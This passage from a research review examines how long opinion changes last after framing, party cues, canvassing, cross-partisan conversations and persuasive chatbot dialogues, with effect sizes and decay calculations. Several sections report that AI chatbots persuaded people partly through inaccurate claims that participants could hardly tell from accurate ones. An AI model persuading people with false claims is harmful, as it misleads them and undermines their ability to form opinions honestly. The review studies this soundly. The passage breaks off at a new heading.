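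Earlier framing experiments also conflict on how long effects last. Coppock cites one by de Vreese in which news about political strategy raised cynicism by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, but a week later the effect was only 0.02 points. In another, by Tewksbury and colleagues, readers of a news story in favour of regulating hog farms were 24.1 percentage points more supportive than readers of a story against it. Three weeks later the gap was 25.2 points. Most people probably knew little about hog farms, so what the researchers called a frame may have been readers' first information on the subject.

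A party cue tells people where a party or its leaders stand, and they can follow it without considering the policy. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt showed Americans the positions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama on five issues, including whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve. Participants moved about half a point on a seven-point scale towards the leader of the party they preferred. Among the 773 people who completed both surveys, 48% of the effect remained three days later, with a margin of error from 10% to 84%.

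They also tested whether people were just repeating remembered answers. A random group of participants saw the cues but gave no opinions in the first survey, so they had no answers to remember. The effect three days later was no smaller in this group.

One of Coppock's 18 experiments also used party endorsements, and none of their effect remained after ten days. The two results are compatible if the effects of party cues last for a few days and then fade. But the immediate effect in Coppock's experiment was only 0.13 standard deviations, which is too small to reliably estimate how much of it remained.

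### Partisan news

Partisan news combines information, framing and party cues. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with material from the conservative channel Fox News and the liberal channel MSNBC. The control groups saw items about food or grocery shopping.

The first experiment began with 7,385 people and was about legalising marijuana. People who read a Fox article opposing legalisation gave answers 0.13 standard deviations more conservative than the control group's, and the difference was 0.21 two weeks later. However, they had chosen another article to read in between, which could have reinforced the first. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

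In the other two experiments, participants said which of nine large technology companies the government should break up. The video experiment began with 3,367 people, of whom 1,830 finished. An MSNBC clip raised the average number of companies chosen by 0.49, but a week later the effect had shrunk to 0.23. A Fox clip lowered the average by 0.31 at first, and the reduction after a week was 0.11, which could be due to chance. In the experiment with articles, the MSNBC article raised the average by 0.17 at first and the increase was 0.24 after a week, while the Fox article's effect went from a reduction of 0.21 to almost nothing. Fewer than 40% of the 3,816 participants in the article experiment took the second survey.

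The team concluded that a short article or clip can have an effect for up to a week. The results are too erratic to give a decay rate, and they don't show that the effect of one format lasts longer than that of the other. The team also wanted to know whether a second exposure adds to the first, but calculated that even a pared-down experiment would need more than 12,000 people.

### One-sided messages without discussion

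Participants in these experiments read or watched messages alone, without deliberating, and nearly all the messages argued for one side. They couldn't get replies to their objections, as they could from another participant or an AI system.

These studies, like the sleeper-effect experiments, are therefore only a loose guide to deliberation. Balanced arguments also partly cancel out, so more of the immediate change in a discussion might come from social cues. That change may fade as quickly as the effect of a party cue.

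An experiment by Chong and Druckman, which Hill and colleagues describe, suggests that careful thought might make opinion changes last longer. Strong arguments about urban growth changed people's opinions, but most of the change had faded 21 days later. It lasted among the small number of people who scored highest on a test of how inclined they were to think arguments through. They had that habit before the experiment, so the result doesn't show whether an hour of moderated discussion would make opinion changes last in other people.

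## Experiments with short conversations between people

Researchers have followed up three kinds of short conversation: doorstep visits by trained canvassers, video calls between supporters of opposing parties, and online meetings with members of the US Congress. These experiments are the closest to brief deliberation because most of the conversations lasted about ten minutes and some about an hour. However, the canvassers and politicians were trying to persuade people.

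### How deep canvassing works

Deep canvassing is a way of persuading voters by listening to them and exchanging personal stories. According to Scientific American, the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed it after the campaign against Proposition 8 failed and California banned same-sex marriage.

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman 2019) describes the steps of a canvassing conversation. A canvasser knocks without an appointment and asks what the voter thinks about a policy and what considerations they see on each side. The canvasser shows interest in the answer and does not criticise it, even if it is hostile to the group in question. Then they exchange stories. In a campaign about immigration, canvassers talked about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked voters to remember being treated with compassion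 at a difficult time. They asked questions that prompted voters to say aloud what the stories implied about the policy. The canvassers waited until then to correct common misconceptions and explain their own views. At the end, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and why. The whole conversation took about ten minutes.

The method is based on the idea that people resist persuasion to protect their self-image. Changing their minds means admitting a mistake, and it can feel like being manipulated. A story is harder to rebut than an argument, and people are less embarrassed to change their minds in front of someone who hasn't judged them. A canvasser who wanted an AI system to refuse to give minors medical advice might ask a father about a time when his child trusted the wrong person, and let him make the connection himself.

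Kalla and Broockman expected the closing question to make people think the issue through, which, under the elaboration likelihood model, should help a change in opinion last. They did not test this.

### The doorstep experiments

In the first prominent study of the method, published in *Science* in 2014, LaCour and Green reported that a short conversation could have a lasting effect on opinions about gay marriage. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) reports that the journal retracted the paper months later, after LaCour admitted falsifying details of the study. Broockman and Kalla had found the problems when they tried to repeat the work.

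Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, ran a new experiment in South Florida with canvassers from the same Los Angeles centre and a local group. They recruited 1,825 registered voters to an online survey that appeared unrelated to canvassing, then randomly assigned half to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling. In total, 501 of these voters came to the door. The later surveys included dozens of unrelated questions, so participants had little reason to connect the surveys with the visit or to give answers that would please the canvasser.

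Voters who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a 100-point "feeling thermometer" than voters who had not. By comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The voters who had these conversations were also more accepting on an index of several questions in all four follow-up surveys, which began after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months. 385 of the 501 voters answered the last survey.

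The evidence on policy is weaker. In the first two follow-ups, the conversation had no effect on support for a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the control group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question from the six-week survey onwards. Treated voters were then 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. Broockman and Kalla had registered this reasoning before the six-week survey, but after seeing two null results.

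The researchers also showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws and asked the question again. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them was 0.40 points. Six weeks later, the effect of the advertisement had disappeared and the gap was 0.30 points, which is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test.

### Which ingredient mattered

In 2018, Kalla and Broockman tested the method on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants. Canvassers in Tennessee and two parts of California reached 2,374 people. One group had the full conversation. This time, a second group had a version without the central step, the exchange of stories. Canvassers still asked these people for their opinions, corrected misconceptions and made their case. A control group talked briefly about something else.

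The full conversation raised support for policies that favour immigrants by 0.11 standard deviations after about a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after an average of four and a half months. Prejudice fell by 0.07, 0.07 and 0.05 standard deviations at the same three times. These estimates include people who opened the door but refused to talk, so the effect on those who did talk was about 50% larger. The effect was still modest, with people strongly supporting 33% of the policies on average after the full conversation, compared with 29% in the control group.

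Without the stories, the average effect was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Monbiot (2026) argues in *Hear This* that ordinary campaign contact fails because of campaigners' methods rather than because of voters. This result gives the argument some support, since five minutes of conventional arguments had almost no effect. But the full conversation averaged 11 minutes, so the extra time might have mattered as well as the stories.

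An experiment on transgender rights in four American cities makes conversation length a less likely explanation. Canvassers showed some of the 1,858 people they reached a video in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to force her to use the men's toilet. They showed others the same video and also exchanged stories with them. The video-only conversations were almost three minutes shorter but worked about as well, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

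The result also casts doubt on the original explanation for the Florida experiment. Broockman and Kalla had thought that remembering being judged helped voters imagine a transgender person's experience. Voters in the video-only group seldom told stories about being judged, yet their attitudes changed too. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) later separated three uses of stories and found support for "perspective-getting", in which people hear about the experiences of someone in the other group.

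It is less clear that listening matters. Both versions of the immigration conversation began with a question about the voter's views, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of listening. *Listen for a change?* argues that earlier research paid too little attention to reasons listening might not make people easier to persuade.

Kalla and Broockman also tried the method by phone, with calls that averaged under seven minutes. Among 2,637 people reached, prejudice against transgender people fell by 0.05 standard deviations after a week and 0.06 after a month. The effect on policy opinions was 0.03 in both surveys, which could have been due to chance in either one alone. Canvassing in the four cities was about half as effective as in Florida. Kalla and Broockman had predicted a smaller effect because the local groups had less experience with long conversations.

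### Video calls between political opponents

In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls, without the script or training that a canvasser has. They measured affective polarisation, which is dislike of people who support the other party.

In the first of two experiments, 478 people talked for about 12 minutes about their idea of a perfect day. Everyone talked to a supporter of the other party, but only the treated group knew it. Immediately afterwards, the treated group was 9 points warmer towards the other party's voters on a 100-point scale, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations. Three months later the effect had disappeared (−0.02). The treated group had also come to think that the other side respected them more (0.45), but this effect disappeared too.

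The effect appears to have decayed completely, but the debriefing at the end of the first survey could also explain the result. If people in the control group learned then that they had enjoyed talking to an opponent, they might have become warmer too, closing the gap between the groups even if nobody's warmth had faded.

Another experiment with video calls had the opposite result. In *Talking Across the Aisle*, Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi (2026) had Democrats and Republicans discuss facts relevant to policy. Talking to an opponent reduced affective polarisation, and the reduction was still present three months later in a survey that disguised its connection with the experiment. The reduction was larger after more emotionally engaged conversations. However, participants had trouble learning from their opponents because they did not trust their opponents' knowledge.

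In their second experiment, with 338 people, Santoro and Broockman varied the topic. As before, talking about a perfect day made people warmer (0.41). Discussing what they liked about their own party, or disliked about the other one, had no significant effect on warmth. People who explained what they liked about their own party felt much less listened to than the control group did.

The other political topic, criticism of the opposing party, had more promising results. People who discussed it talked the longest, about 18 minutes, and often agreed with criticisms of their own side. They rated conversation between the parties as more important, and there were weak signs that their policy opinions moved towards the other party's. The experiment had no follow-up, so it doesn't show how long these effects lasted.

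*The role of topic choice in cross-partisan conversations* notes that researchers still disagree about whether such conversations should confront political differences or avoid them. Deliberation has to confront them. For example, participants who must choose a rule about medical advice for teenagers need to discuss their disagreement, even if chatting about a perfect day would make them like each other more.

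### Online town halls and other group discussions

Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues (2015), in *Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion*, studied deliberation lasting closer to an hour. In 2006, 12 members of the US House of Representatives held 19 online town halls about immigration, each with about 20 constituents. Everyone received background reading from non-partisan sources. The researchers then invited a random group to the sessions, and the control group had only the reading. Participants typed questions and comments, and the politician answered by voice for 35 minutes. After the politician left, participants discussed the issue in a chat room for another 25 minutes.

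A week later, attendees had moved 0.144 points, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards their representative's position on a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. They had moved only 0.033 points on the level of legal immigration, which the sessions barely covered. The contrast suggests that attendees changed their minds because of the discussion of citizenship rather than a general liking for the politician. But the politician took a side and did most of the talking, so the sessions were informed persuasion with an open discussion at the end.

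In July 2008, 175 people attended a single larger session with Senator Carl Levin about the treatment of terrorism suspects. In a survey a week later, they had moved 0.092 towards his position on waterboarding, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Their approval of him had risen by 0.107. Three months after that survey, the effect on approval was 0.049, 46% of its earlier size.

Minozzi and colleagues call the long-term effect surprisingly strong, but the margin of error for the later figure runs from about −0.04 to 0.14, so the effect could have vanished or not declined at all. Attendance also made people 13 percentage points more likely to report voting for Levin in November, and 10 points more likely to report voting for their representative in the 2006 experiment, but both estimates are imprecise.

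These two experiments appear to be the only randomised ones that tested group discussions of two hours or less and followed up after at least two weeks. In both, the researchers report policy opinions only from the survey a week after the session, and the later results are about approval and votes. The results therefore don't show what share of any change in the opinions people discussed lasted, which is the figure a developer would most want to know.

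For *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (2023), Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues organised 39 moderated text discussions about immigration, each with two to nine people. The sessions lasted 45 minutes to an hour and covered arguments for and against three approaches, with no politician present. One comparison group worked through the same material alone, and another could skip it.

Group discussion raised the average of 41 measures, including satisfaction, knowledge and trust, by 5.8 percentage points compared with the group that could skip the material. Working alone raised it by 3.3 points. People who took part in a discussion were more likely than those who worked alone to think they had changed their minds, but they scored no better on a factual quiz. The format is almost exactly what a developer might use, but the only survey came straight after the session, so the experiment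 doesn't show whether the effects lasted.

In *We Need to Talk*, Levendusky and Stecula (2021) brought Democrats and Republicans together in groups to discuss an article about how much the parties have in common. Their affective polarisation was lower than that of people who had read and discussed something non-political, and Santoro and Broockman report that the effect lasted at least a week. Because the article stressed common ground, the discussion may not have caused all of the effect.

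### Why some effects lasted longer

The table compares the first and last estimates from experiments that measured the same outcome more than once. The town hall figures are fractions of the answer scale, and the others are in standard deviations. The percentages are rough because rounding matters when effects are this small.

| Conversation | Outcome | First survey | Last survey | Share remaining |
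|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing on immigration | Policy opinions | 0.11 after a week | 0.08 after 4.5 months | 73% |
| Canvassing on immigration | Prejudice | 0.07 after a week | 0.05 after 4.5 months | 71% |
| Canvassing on transgender rights, with video and stories | Policy opinions | 0.09 after a week | 0.07 after a month | 78% |
| Canvassing on transgender rights, with video only | Policy opinions | 0.07 after a week | 0.05 after a month | 71% |
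| Town hall with Levin | Approval of Levin | 0.107 after a week | 0.049 after three months | 46% |
| Calls about a perfect day | Warmth towards opponents | 0.34 the same day | −0.02 after three months | None |

Part of the difference comes from when the researchers measured. Santoro and Broockman surveyed people as soon as the call ended, while the canvassing surveys began at least three days after the visit. Party cues lose about half their effect in that time. If the immigration conversations had an effect of 0.22 on the day and it halved within a week, the share remaining after four and a half months would be 36%, not 73%. The canvassing experiments show that the effect left after a week faded slowly, but not how much had faded before then.

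Whether a conversation changes warmth or a policy opinion explains less than it seems to about how long the change lasts. The Florida canvassers also changed warmth, by a similar number of points, and the broader change in acceptance lasted three months. What people already knew about the group may matter more. Many voters had probably heard little about transgender people, so one story could make up much of what they later recalled. Most Americans already have many opinions about Democrats and Republicans, so a pleasant chat is only one of many things they consider.

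Santoro and Broockman suggest that people also return to the social surroundings that made them dislike the other party. That is plausible, but opposing messages don't always erase an effect. The effects of the immigration canvass lasted for months, even though it took place before the 2018 midterm elections, when President Trump was repeatedly warning about a caravan of migrants. In the experiments on transgender rights, the effects also survived an opposing advertisement, though a single advertisement in a survey is a much milder test than months of hostile news.

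Any of these effects could be smaller among the general public, because the participants were willing to take part. Only 478 of the 4,506 people invited to the first set of video calls began one. The town halls attracted less partisan people, according to Ohio State News' *Persuasive power*, and 94% of participants said they would do it again. Canvassed voters had not volunteered for a conversation, but they had agreed to take surveys and then opened the door to a stranger. Still, it's hard to see why being willing to talk would make warmth fade sooner.

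Training may be a better explanation. Deep canvassers asked people to explain their views, draw conclusions from stories and say whether they had changed their minds. The people on the video calls were given a topic but no other instructions. No experiment has compared trained and untrained speakers on the same topic with the same follow-up, so the training explanation remains a guess. A moderator can ask participants in a deliberation for reasons, as a canvasser would, but can't make the other participants listen without judging.

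## Experiments with short conversations with AI systems

In these experiments, researchers write instructions for a chatbot, randomly assign people to talk with it by text, and survey them again later. They don't have to train canvassers or get two strangers online at the same time. In most of the experiments with a follow-up, researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for one side, so they tested persuasion rather than deliberation.

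### After one month

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked about politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could stop after two exchanges but continued for seven on average, which took nine minutes.

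Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. In a follow-up survey a month later, 36% of the effect of one conversation and 42% of the effect of another remained, or between 3 and 4 points.

The team also compared eight strategies, including storytelling and an imitation of deep canvassing, and found that giving facts and evidence persuaded people most. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some of what participants still believed a month later may have been false.

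Choices between candidates seem harder to shift for long. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, over 2,300 people took part in late summer 2024 and talked for about six minutes. More than a month later, 84% answered a follow-up survey.

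Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect persisted. This is not a retained share in the usual sense, because they compared each person's change at follow-up with the same person's change straight after the conversation. On average, someone who had moved 10 points during the conversation was still 3.4 points from where they had started. They chose this method because a small effect is hard to detect by comparing groups. In their simulations, a group comparison found a statistically significant effect at follow-up 41% of the time, while their method found one 85% of the time.

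People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's arguments. A participant might correct a careless first answer, or reconsider because someone asked the question twice. If they keep the new answer, the method wrongly counts it as a lasting effect of the conversation. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, but think such confounding is unlikely because only minutes separated the first two measurements.

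The ordinary comparison between the two groups gives a retained share of 26% for candidate preference and, for how likely people were to vote, 42% among Harris supporters and 36% among Trump supporters. None of these three effects was still statistically significant. The only significant difference at follow-up was in the probability of voting for Harris, where the gap between the groups fell from 3.06 percentage points to 2.97. For the probability of voting for Trump, the gap fell from 2.22 points to 0.04. These gaps imply retained shares of 97% and 2% on two nearly opposite questions, which mostly shows how noisy such small effects are.

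In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) take the remaining third as evidence against the criticism that the shifts were volatile and inconsequential. The group comparison is too imprecise to settle that. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear how they would have reacted outside an experiment.

### Correcting false beliefs

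In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The result was surprising because influential theories hold that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence.

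Other researchers have repeated or extended the work. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which belief fell after two rounds of conversation, whether the researchers described the chatbot as a machine or a human. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues used the method on false beliefs about stolen elections. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used it on conspiracy theories about Jews in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

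The closest later test with a follow-up over the same period was *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025), which adapted Costello's method to psychological myths, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Each of the 375 participants explained why they believed the myth they had rated most likely to be true. Some then discussed it for three rounds with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it, while others read a textbook-style passage. A control group talked to the same model about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The table gives the average belief in the myth, from 0 to 100, among people who answered every survey.

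| | Before | Straight after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| AI conversation about something else | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

After adjusting for people's initial beliefs, the difference between the AI conversation group and the control group was 36.6 points immediately after the conversation, 29.1 after ten days and 20.0 after two months. About 80% of the original difference remained at ten days and 55% at two months.

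The gap between the two groups narrowed mostly because belief in the control group fell from 85 to 75, although nobody had corrected the myth for them. Regression to the mean would produce such a fall, because the survey selected the myth that each person had rated highest. If the same effect also lowered ratings in the treated group, its rise from 52 to 57 understates how far people were returning to the myth.

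After two months, the AI conversation's advantage over the textbook passage was about 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Corbett and Tangen suggest two possible reasons the conversation worked. It may have made people examine their reasons, or the chatbot may have explained things so smoothly that the correction felt true without changing much of their underlying thinking. They think the fading effect fits the second explanation better. The correction also did not extend to other myths, whereas Costello and colleagues found that people became more sceptical of other conspiracy theories.

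### Eighteen weeks after a four-minute chat

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed people for longer. The topic was whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys, which most economists support but most Americans do not. Participants spent about four minutes on an exchange with GPT-3.5, which argued in favour, while a control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. Of the 632 people in the first survey, 350 answered the last one.

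Compared with the control group, the chat had an effect of 0.42 standard deviations immediately afterwards, 0.26 after a week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after eighteen. The last two effects were not statistically significant. Sheen nevertheless concludes that the change persisted, because people who had talked to the chatbot were still more favourable at eighteen weeks than at the start (4.27 against 3.95 on a nine-point scale). The control group had hardly changed, so the estimated effect at eighteen weeks was still positive, but its margin of error includes both zero and the whole immediate change of nearly 0.6 points.

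Sheen also reports that only arguments told as stories still had a statistically significant effect after seven weeks. This is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer, because the effects of the other arguments were nearly significant and a direct test found no difference between the two kinds of argument.

A second experiment, with 867 people and GPT-4o, covered kidney sales and free trade. The effect fell from 0.36 standard deviations to 0.13 within a week and was no longer significant. A week after the chat, Sheen asked participants to write down an argument they had heard. Their accuracy was uncorrelated with how far their opinion had moved (r = −0.01). This fits on-line processing, in which people remember their conclusion but forget the reasons for it, better than it fits Zaller's model. But the test is crude, because one remembered argument reveals little about what else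 came to mind.

### Ten months later

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran experiments in which people and AI systems tried to persuade members of the British public in text conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, two OpenAI models, and one model each from Google and xAI.

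Three of the four experiments were about opinions. Each conversation concerned one of ten policy positions and lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were more persuasive than every group of humans, including debaters who had spent hours researching the topics and could win £1,000.

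In September 2026 the team invited all participants back. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people, roughly two thirds of those who had taken part, rated the same positions again. They did so five to ten months after their conversations, with a median of ten. The table gives the effects for the conversations whose positions these people rated again.

| Persuader | Straight after | At follow-up | Margin of error at follow-up | Share remaining |
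|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

At the follow-up, the AI systems' effect was small but still statistically significant, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The AI systems' lead over the humans had shrunk from more than 5 points to 1.5. People who had talked to an AI system and people who had talked to a human were equally likely to return, and the lead remained after checks for attrition. However, the follow-up was not preregistered, and the lower end of the margin of error for the AI systems' effect is close to zero.

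Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it straight after talking to an AI system. The averages ten months later suggest that few of these changes lasted, so a vote held straight after the conversations would have given a very different result from one held then.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Those who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. When the team gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The charity had still received the original donations, just as a candidate keeps votes won by an advertisement the day before an election.

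Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as inattention, or as people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained. But some of the 11 points that disappeared could still have been politeness, in which case more than 14% of the real effect lasted.

The team also considers the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that opinions changed with less scrutiny fade faster. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the team limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems lost their advantage over the best debaters. Receiving so many claims so quickly may have left people little chance to examine each one or think of objections. If so, the model predicts that the AI systems'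 effect would fade faster than the debaters', but the AI systems kept at least as large a share of theirs.

This result is weaker evidence against the model than it appears. The margin of error allows a retained share from below zero to 26% for the human effect and from 3% to 26% for the AI effect, so the human effect could have faded more slowly without the follow-up showing it. Nobody measured elaboration directly, either. A long reply might discourage careful thought, but it also contains more new information, and in Coppock's experiments the effects of new information lasted longer than those of framing.

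### Why a constant half-life doesn't fit

The two British projects can be combined to check how an effect declines. The midpoint of the one-month figures for GPT-4o is 39%. If the effect kept shrinking at the same rate, its half-life would be:

h = 30 days × ln 2 ÷ (−ln 0.39) ≈ 22 days

If each further month left 39% of the previous month's effect, about 0.008% (0.39¹⁰) would remain after ten months. An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. The measured effect was 1.9 points, and even the lower end of its margin of error, 0.4 points, is hundreds of times larger than the prediction.

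The same mismatch appears if we start from the ten-month figure. If 14% of the effect remains after ten months and it faded at a constant rate, its half-life is about three and a half months. After one month, 82% of it would then remain, more than twice as much as the 2025 experiment found.

Decay therefore probably slows over time. A power law that passes through 39% at one month predicts about 21% at ten months, or 2.7 points, which is within the margin of error. A curve that falls to a permanent floor of 14% also fits, if the rest of the effect has a half-life of 17 days. Two figures aren't enough to tell whether the remaining effect will last or keep shrinking slowly.

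This conclusion depends on treating two different projects as one. The 2025 follow-up covered only GPT-4o, which used a variety of strategies in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The later experiments used GPT-4o and five other models, and told them to focus on information. They also covered only ten positions, which the debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well. Perhaps the effects of these later conversations faded more slowly from the start, at a constant rate. But the effect of the op-eds hardly fell between day 10 and day 30, and that slowdown appeared within a single experiment.

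An average effect can also fade more slowly over time even if no individual's opinion change does. Suppose 15% of an effect comes from people who keep their new opinion for good, and 85% from people who drop it within weeks. The average falls steeply and then levels off at 15% of its original size. For someone planning a consultation, this would be quite different from everyone keeping 15% of their change.

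### Conversations meant to prompt reflection

A chatbot can also ask questions instead of arguing for a position. Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tried this with 400 Americans in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*. Intellectual humility means recognizing that one's beliefs may be wrong, and psychologists usually treat it as a stable trait.

The conversation with GPT-4.1 had three four-minute stages. In the first, participants explained intellectual humility in their own words. In the second, they applied it to situations the chatbot described, and in the third, they thought of examples from their own lives or invented new ones. After each answer, the chatbot replied in a sentence or two and asked one open question. The control group spent the same time talking about health care, pets or firefighters.

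Humility rose 0.187 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a seven-point scale. The effect was still 0.187 points fourteen days later, whereas the op-eds had lost about half their effect after ten days. However, the margin of error for the change between the two surveys was about 0.09 points in either direction, so the effect could have fallen by almost half.

The effect is also hard to interpret. Participants rated themselves on statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" after the chatbot had just spent 12 minutes encouraging that attitude. They may have become humbler, or learned which answers a humble person gives and remembered them two weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten reply that scores on such questionnaires correlate with relevant behaviour, including seeking information, and that good behavioural tests do not yet exist.

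The conversation also was not a deliberation, because although the chatbot asked questions, its instructions were to promote humility, and participants did not weigh the case against humility. Even if the change was real, it might make other opinions less stable, since people who are more willing to be wrong should be easier to persuade next time.

Other attempts to use conversation to make people think harder have produced weaker results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no evidence that an interactive conversation designed to encourage elaboration persuaded participants more than a single generic message. This doesn't rule out a difference in how long the change lasts, which is where the elaboration likelihood model predicts careful thought will matter most.

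Repeated conversations might be another way to make a change last. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians talked to the same model once a week for four weeks about the same topic, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Their conviction in their initial position barely changed. But the chat interface encouraged them to challenge what the model wrote, and the researchers relied on participants' own reports of how much their views had changed. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether a second or third persuasive conversation would preserve the effect of the first.

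### Facts and policy opinions

The retained shares in the table come from different topics, models and groups of people, so the differences between rows have many possible causes.

| Conversation | What changed | Time to follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on intellectual humility | Self-reported humility | 14 days | 100% |
| GPT-4o on British politics | Policy opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
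| Chatbots on the 2024 US election | Candidate preference | Over a month | 26%, not significant |
| Claude on psychological myths | Factual beliefs | 2 months | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 on kidney sales | Policy opinion | 18 weeks | 31%, not significant |
| Six AI models on British policies | Policy opinions | 5–10 months | 14% |

Changes in factual beliefs seem to have lasted better than changes in policy opinions, since 55% of the change remained after two months for the myths and less than half remained after one month for British politics. This difference makes sense because a person who learns that brain scans show activity throughout the brain has lost the main reason for believing the 10% myth, and hardly anyone will campaign to restore it. After a chatbot corrects a fact behind a policy opinion, the person's values and loyalties can still reverse the change, and newspapers and friends will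 repeat the opposing arguments.

For example, a participant might learn from a chatbot how often AI systems get a dose wrong, and decide to support the rule that they should refuse to give minors medical advice. Six months later, she may still remember the error rate but oppose the rule again because of her earlier belief that teenagers deserve honest answers. If researchers asked her only about the rule, they would conclude that the effect had disappeared. They would also have to ask about the error rate to find out that she remembered what she had learned but weighed it differently.

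Accuracy probably also affects how long a change lasts, because someone who later discovers that a claim was false has a reason to change back. In the experiments on myths and conspiracy theories, the chatbot usually argued for something true, so whatever participants read afterwards was likely to support it. In the 2026 experiments on policy, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell them apart.

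None of these experiments randomly assigned people to discuss either a fact or a policy and then followed both groups for the same time. The experiments on false beliefs also recruited people who held them strongly, which left room for a large immediate effect and made it easier to measure how much of that effect remained. Changes in factual beliefs may plausibly last longer than changes in policy opinions, but this is untested. Chatbots can also shift moral judgements, and those changes may follow a different pattern.

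### From one-sided argument to balanced discussion

These experiments show that a conversation of about 15 minutes can have a measurable effect on opinions most of a year later, but that a survey taken right afterwards greatly overstates this lasting effect. Both findings matter to anyone who plans to act on opinions collected at the end of a session. The decay also slows over time, so a follow-up after one week is a poor guide to how much of the change will remain after ten months.

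The retained shares don't apply to balanced deliberation, where opposite shifts in opinion can cancel out. Taking 14% of an average shift close to zero would not give a useful prediction.

Hearing only one side could also make an opinion change less likely to last, because someone persuaded by a chatbot may not hear the best counterargument until after the conversation.

Researchers could test how long opinion changes last by giving the same chatbot different instructions for three randomly assigned groups. One group would hear the case for a rule, another would hear the cases for and against it, and a third would talk about pets. Because averages can hide individual changes, the researchers would need to track which people switched sides and how many of them still held their new position after one month and after ten. They would then compare these results with the ordinary switching in the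 group that talked about pets.

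## Deliberative polls and citizens' panels surveyed again months later

Deliberative polls and citizens' panels test deliberation rather than persuasion. Most last a weekend or less, some only a few hours. Organisers seldom survey participants again months later, and when they do, they don't always survey a control group.

### America in One Room

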